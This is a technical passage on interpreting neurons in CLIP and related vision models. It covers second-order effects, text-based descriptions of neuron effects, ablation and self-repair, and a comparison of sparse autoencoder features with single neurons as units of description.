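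A neuron can affect the output in several ways. Its direct effect, which travels along the residual stream without passing through later blocks, is nearly constant in CLIP and so says little about an image. Its indirect effect is the total change in the output when a researcher replaces its activation. This is hard to interpret because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for the change. The second-order effect lies between these two. It is what the neuron writes into the tokens, carried to the class token by later attention heads and from there to the output:

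effect on image I = Σ pᵢ(I) × aᵢ(I) × (P W w)

The sum runs over all tokens i and all heads in later layers. The neuron's activation at token i is pᵢ, and aᵢ is the head's attention weight from the class token to token i. The vector w contains the neuron's output weights, W is the head's matrix, and P projects the result into CLIP's shared image-text space. Only p and a depend on the image.

This weighting matters when choosing top images. An activation of 3.0 at a patch with an attention weight of 0.001 contributes 0.003, while an activation of 0.5 at a patch with a weight of 0.2 contributes 0.1. The neuron may therefore hardly affect the output on the image where its activation is highest. The formula also removes the arbitrary choice between averaging over patches and taking the maximum, because it uses the network's own weights.

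To find out where neurons' effects matter, the researchers replaced each effect with its average, for all neurons in a layer at once. Accuracy on ImageNet fell most for layers 8 to 10. Accuracy hardly changed when they replaced each neuron's effect only on the images where it was small, but it dropped substantially when they replaced the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest. They conclude that each neuron's effect is significant on less than 2 per cent of images. Because they changed a whole layer each time, the experiment supports this figure for neurons in general but does not establish it for any particular neuron.

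### Turning the effect into words

A neuron's effect points in roughly the same direction on every image where the effect is large. Gandelsman and colleagues found this direction with principal component analysis, which identifies the line along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 9, it captured 48 per cent of the variation in the effects, compared with 11 per cent for the indirect effects. Keeping only this direction, scaled for each image, barely reduced accuracy.

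Because r lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, they could approximate it with a weighted sum of text vectors:

r ≈ γ₁ × (vector of text 1) + γ₂ × (vector of text 2) + …

A standard algorithm picks the texts one by one from a pool, such as the 30,000 most common English words or about 28,000 image descriptions written by ChatGPT. A weight can be negative. For layer 9, the leading words for three neurons were:

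| Neuron | Leading words |
|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet |

The words for neuron 4 suggest a theme (winter), but those for neuron 2914 have no single theme, and the images on which it has the largest effects show both cars and boats. It took 128 texts per neuron to bring accuracy close to the original. Four words are therefore only part of a description, and a full one is far longer than any label scored in the usual tests.

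They also tested whether the words predict the network's mistakes. If one neuron pushes CLIP's output towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a yacht in a picture should push CLIP slightly towards "cabriolet". For each pair of classes, they took the 100 neurons that mattered most for telling the two apart, collected words that these neurons associate with the wrong class, and generated pictures of the right class containing those things. CLIP misclassified an average of 23 out of 100 dog pictures as deer. The average was below 1 with random neurons, and 3 with words chosen for their resemblance to the difference between the classes. For four other pairs, CLIP misclassified 5 to 8 pictures out of 100, more than with any alternative method, though for birds and frogs the lead was within the variation between runs. The descriptions therefore capture something the network uses, at least for groups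 of neurons.

The method does not measure how a neuron changes where later heads attend or how it influences later neurons. It also needs an embedding space shared with text. In an ordinary classifier, which lacks one, a researcher could instead project the neuron's effect onto the class weights to get a list of classes whose scores the neuron raises or lowers.

### When inputs and effects disagree

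The top images for neuron 2914 don't share a clear theme, but its effect is approximately one direction, which a researcher can write down as a weighted list. Register neurons are a more extreme case because they have a clear function but no visual concept. A description method that relies only on finding a common theme in top images could fail on both.

A description can also fit a unit's inputs well when the unit has no effect on the prediction. Suppose a hidden unit in the last MLP block of ViT-B/16 is active at every patch that shows a bird's head and nowhere else. "Bird's head" would be an excellent description of its inputs, but the unit could not affect the prediction, because no later attention block carries its output from the patches to the class token.

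Sparse features can have describable effects too. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, uses CLIP to process them. Pach and colleagues inserted a sparse autoencoder after LLaVA's CLIP encoder and fixed one feature at a high value while LLaVA processed a blank white picture. Fixing a "pencil" feature this way turned a love poem into a poem about pencils. They repeated this with 1,000 features, asking for a one-word answer each time. The average similarity between the answer and the images that most activate the feature rose from 0.21 to 0.26. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names score 0.19, and correct pairs score 0.28. They did not test raw coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show that features are better for steering LLaVA's output.

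### Removing one neuron

Ablation, replacing a neuron's activation with zero or with its average, tests whether the neuron affects the model's output as its description suggests. When Ji and colleagues removed the neuron for cats' eyes from ResNet-50, accuracy fell mainly for cats and their relatives, as expected from the description. They report a similar pattern in ViT-B/16 but give no figures for it.

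Their neurons lie just before the classifier, where the effect of ablation is simple to calculate. The score of class c is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so replacing coordinate k changes it by

change = W_ck × (new value − old value)

where W_ck is the weight of coordinate k for class c. Suppose a coordinate has a value of 2.5 on a photograph and an average of 0.5. If its weights are 0.4 for "tabby", 0.3 for "Persian cat" and −0.1 for "trailer truck", replacing it with its average changes the three scores by −0.8, −0.6 and +0.2. No later layer can compensate.

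If removing a neuron lowers the model's accuracy on cats, that result fits the label "cats' eyes", but it fits "whiskers" and "cat" equally well. To separate these labels, a researcher could repeat the ablation on photographs of cats seen from behind. If accuracy falls just as much on those photographs, the neuron does more than detect eyes. The drop should also be larger than the drop from removing other neurons with similar activations.

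In earlier layers, an ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence against a description. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced all the activations in layer 9 with averages, accuracy was still 52 per cent. When they replaced only the second-order effects, so that later layers could not adjust, accuracy was 30 per cent. They attribute the difference to self-repair. If a network can partly compensate for losing a whole layer's information, it can probably compensate even better for losing one neuron.

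### Keeping the neuron or giving it up

Some researchers have stopped describing single neurons because so few seemed describable. According to Bouanani and colleagues, only about 20 per cent of neurons met the criteria of FALCON, the describer that relies on crops, so its developers turned to groups of neurons that are active together. The low share is weak support for that decision, since FALCON also failed on most of the class neurons in ResNet-50, which certainly have a concept. Bouanani and colleagues kept to single neurons, objecting that searching for groups adds settings that are highly sensitive to the choice of network and dataset.

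*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that even the neuron is too coarse a unit, because its second-order effect combines the paths through all attention heads in a mixture that is hard to interpret. The paper instead describes pairs of one neuron and one head. It studies the convolutional version of CLIP, so its results may not carry over to the transformer version, where the second-order effects lay roughly along one direction.

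Sparse features have drawbacks that neurons don't. A layer's coordinates contain all of its information, but the autoencoder with 20 active features for CLIP's final vector lost a third of the variance. One type of autoencoder that Chiaburu and colleagues tested preserved almost 99 per cent of the variance in DINO, but it used 100 features per patch, so a person would have to read 100 labels to interpret one patch. The features also depend on the autoencoder's design and training data, so two researchers who study the same layer may describe different units.

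The case for giving up the neuron as the unit of description is strongest for output coordinates, which have no privileged basis and were the only neurons tested in either comparison. The modest gain in DINO suggests that some of their descriptions fail because of the choice of unit, though probably more fail because of the describer. Hidden units do have a privileged basis, which makes them more plausible as natural units. A fair test would take equal-sized random samples of hidden units, sparse features and random directions from the same MLP layer, and run one describer on all three. The descriptions would have to be scored on ordinary photographs, with negative activations treated the same way for every unit.
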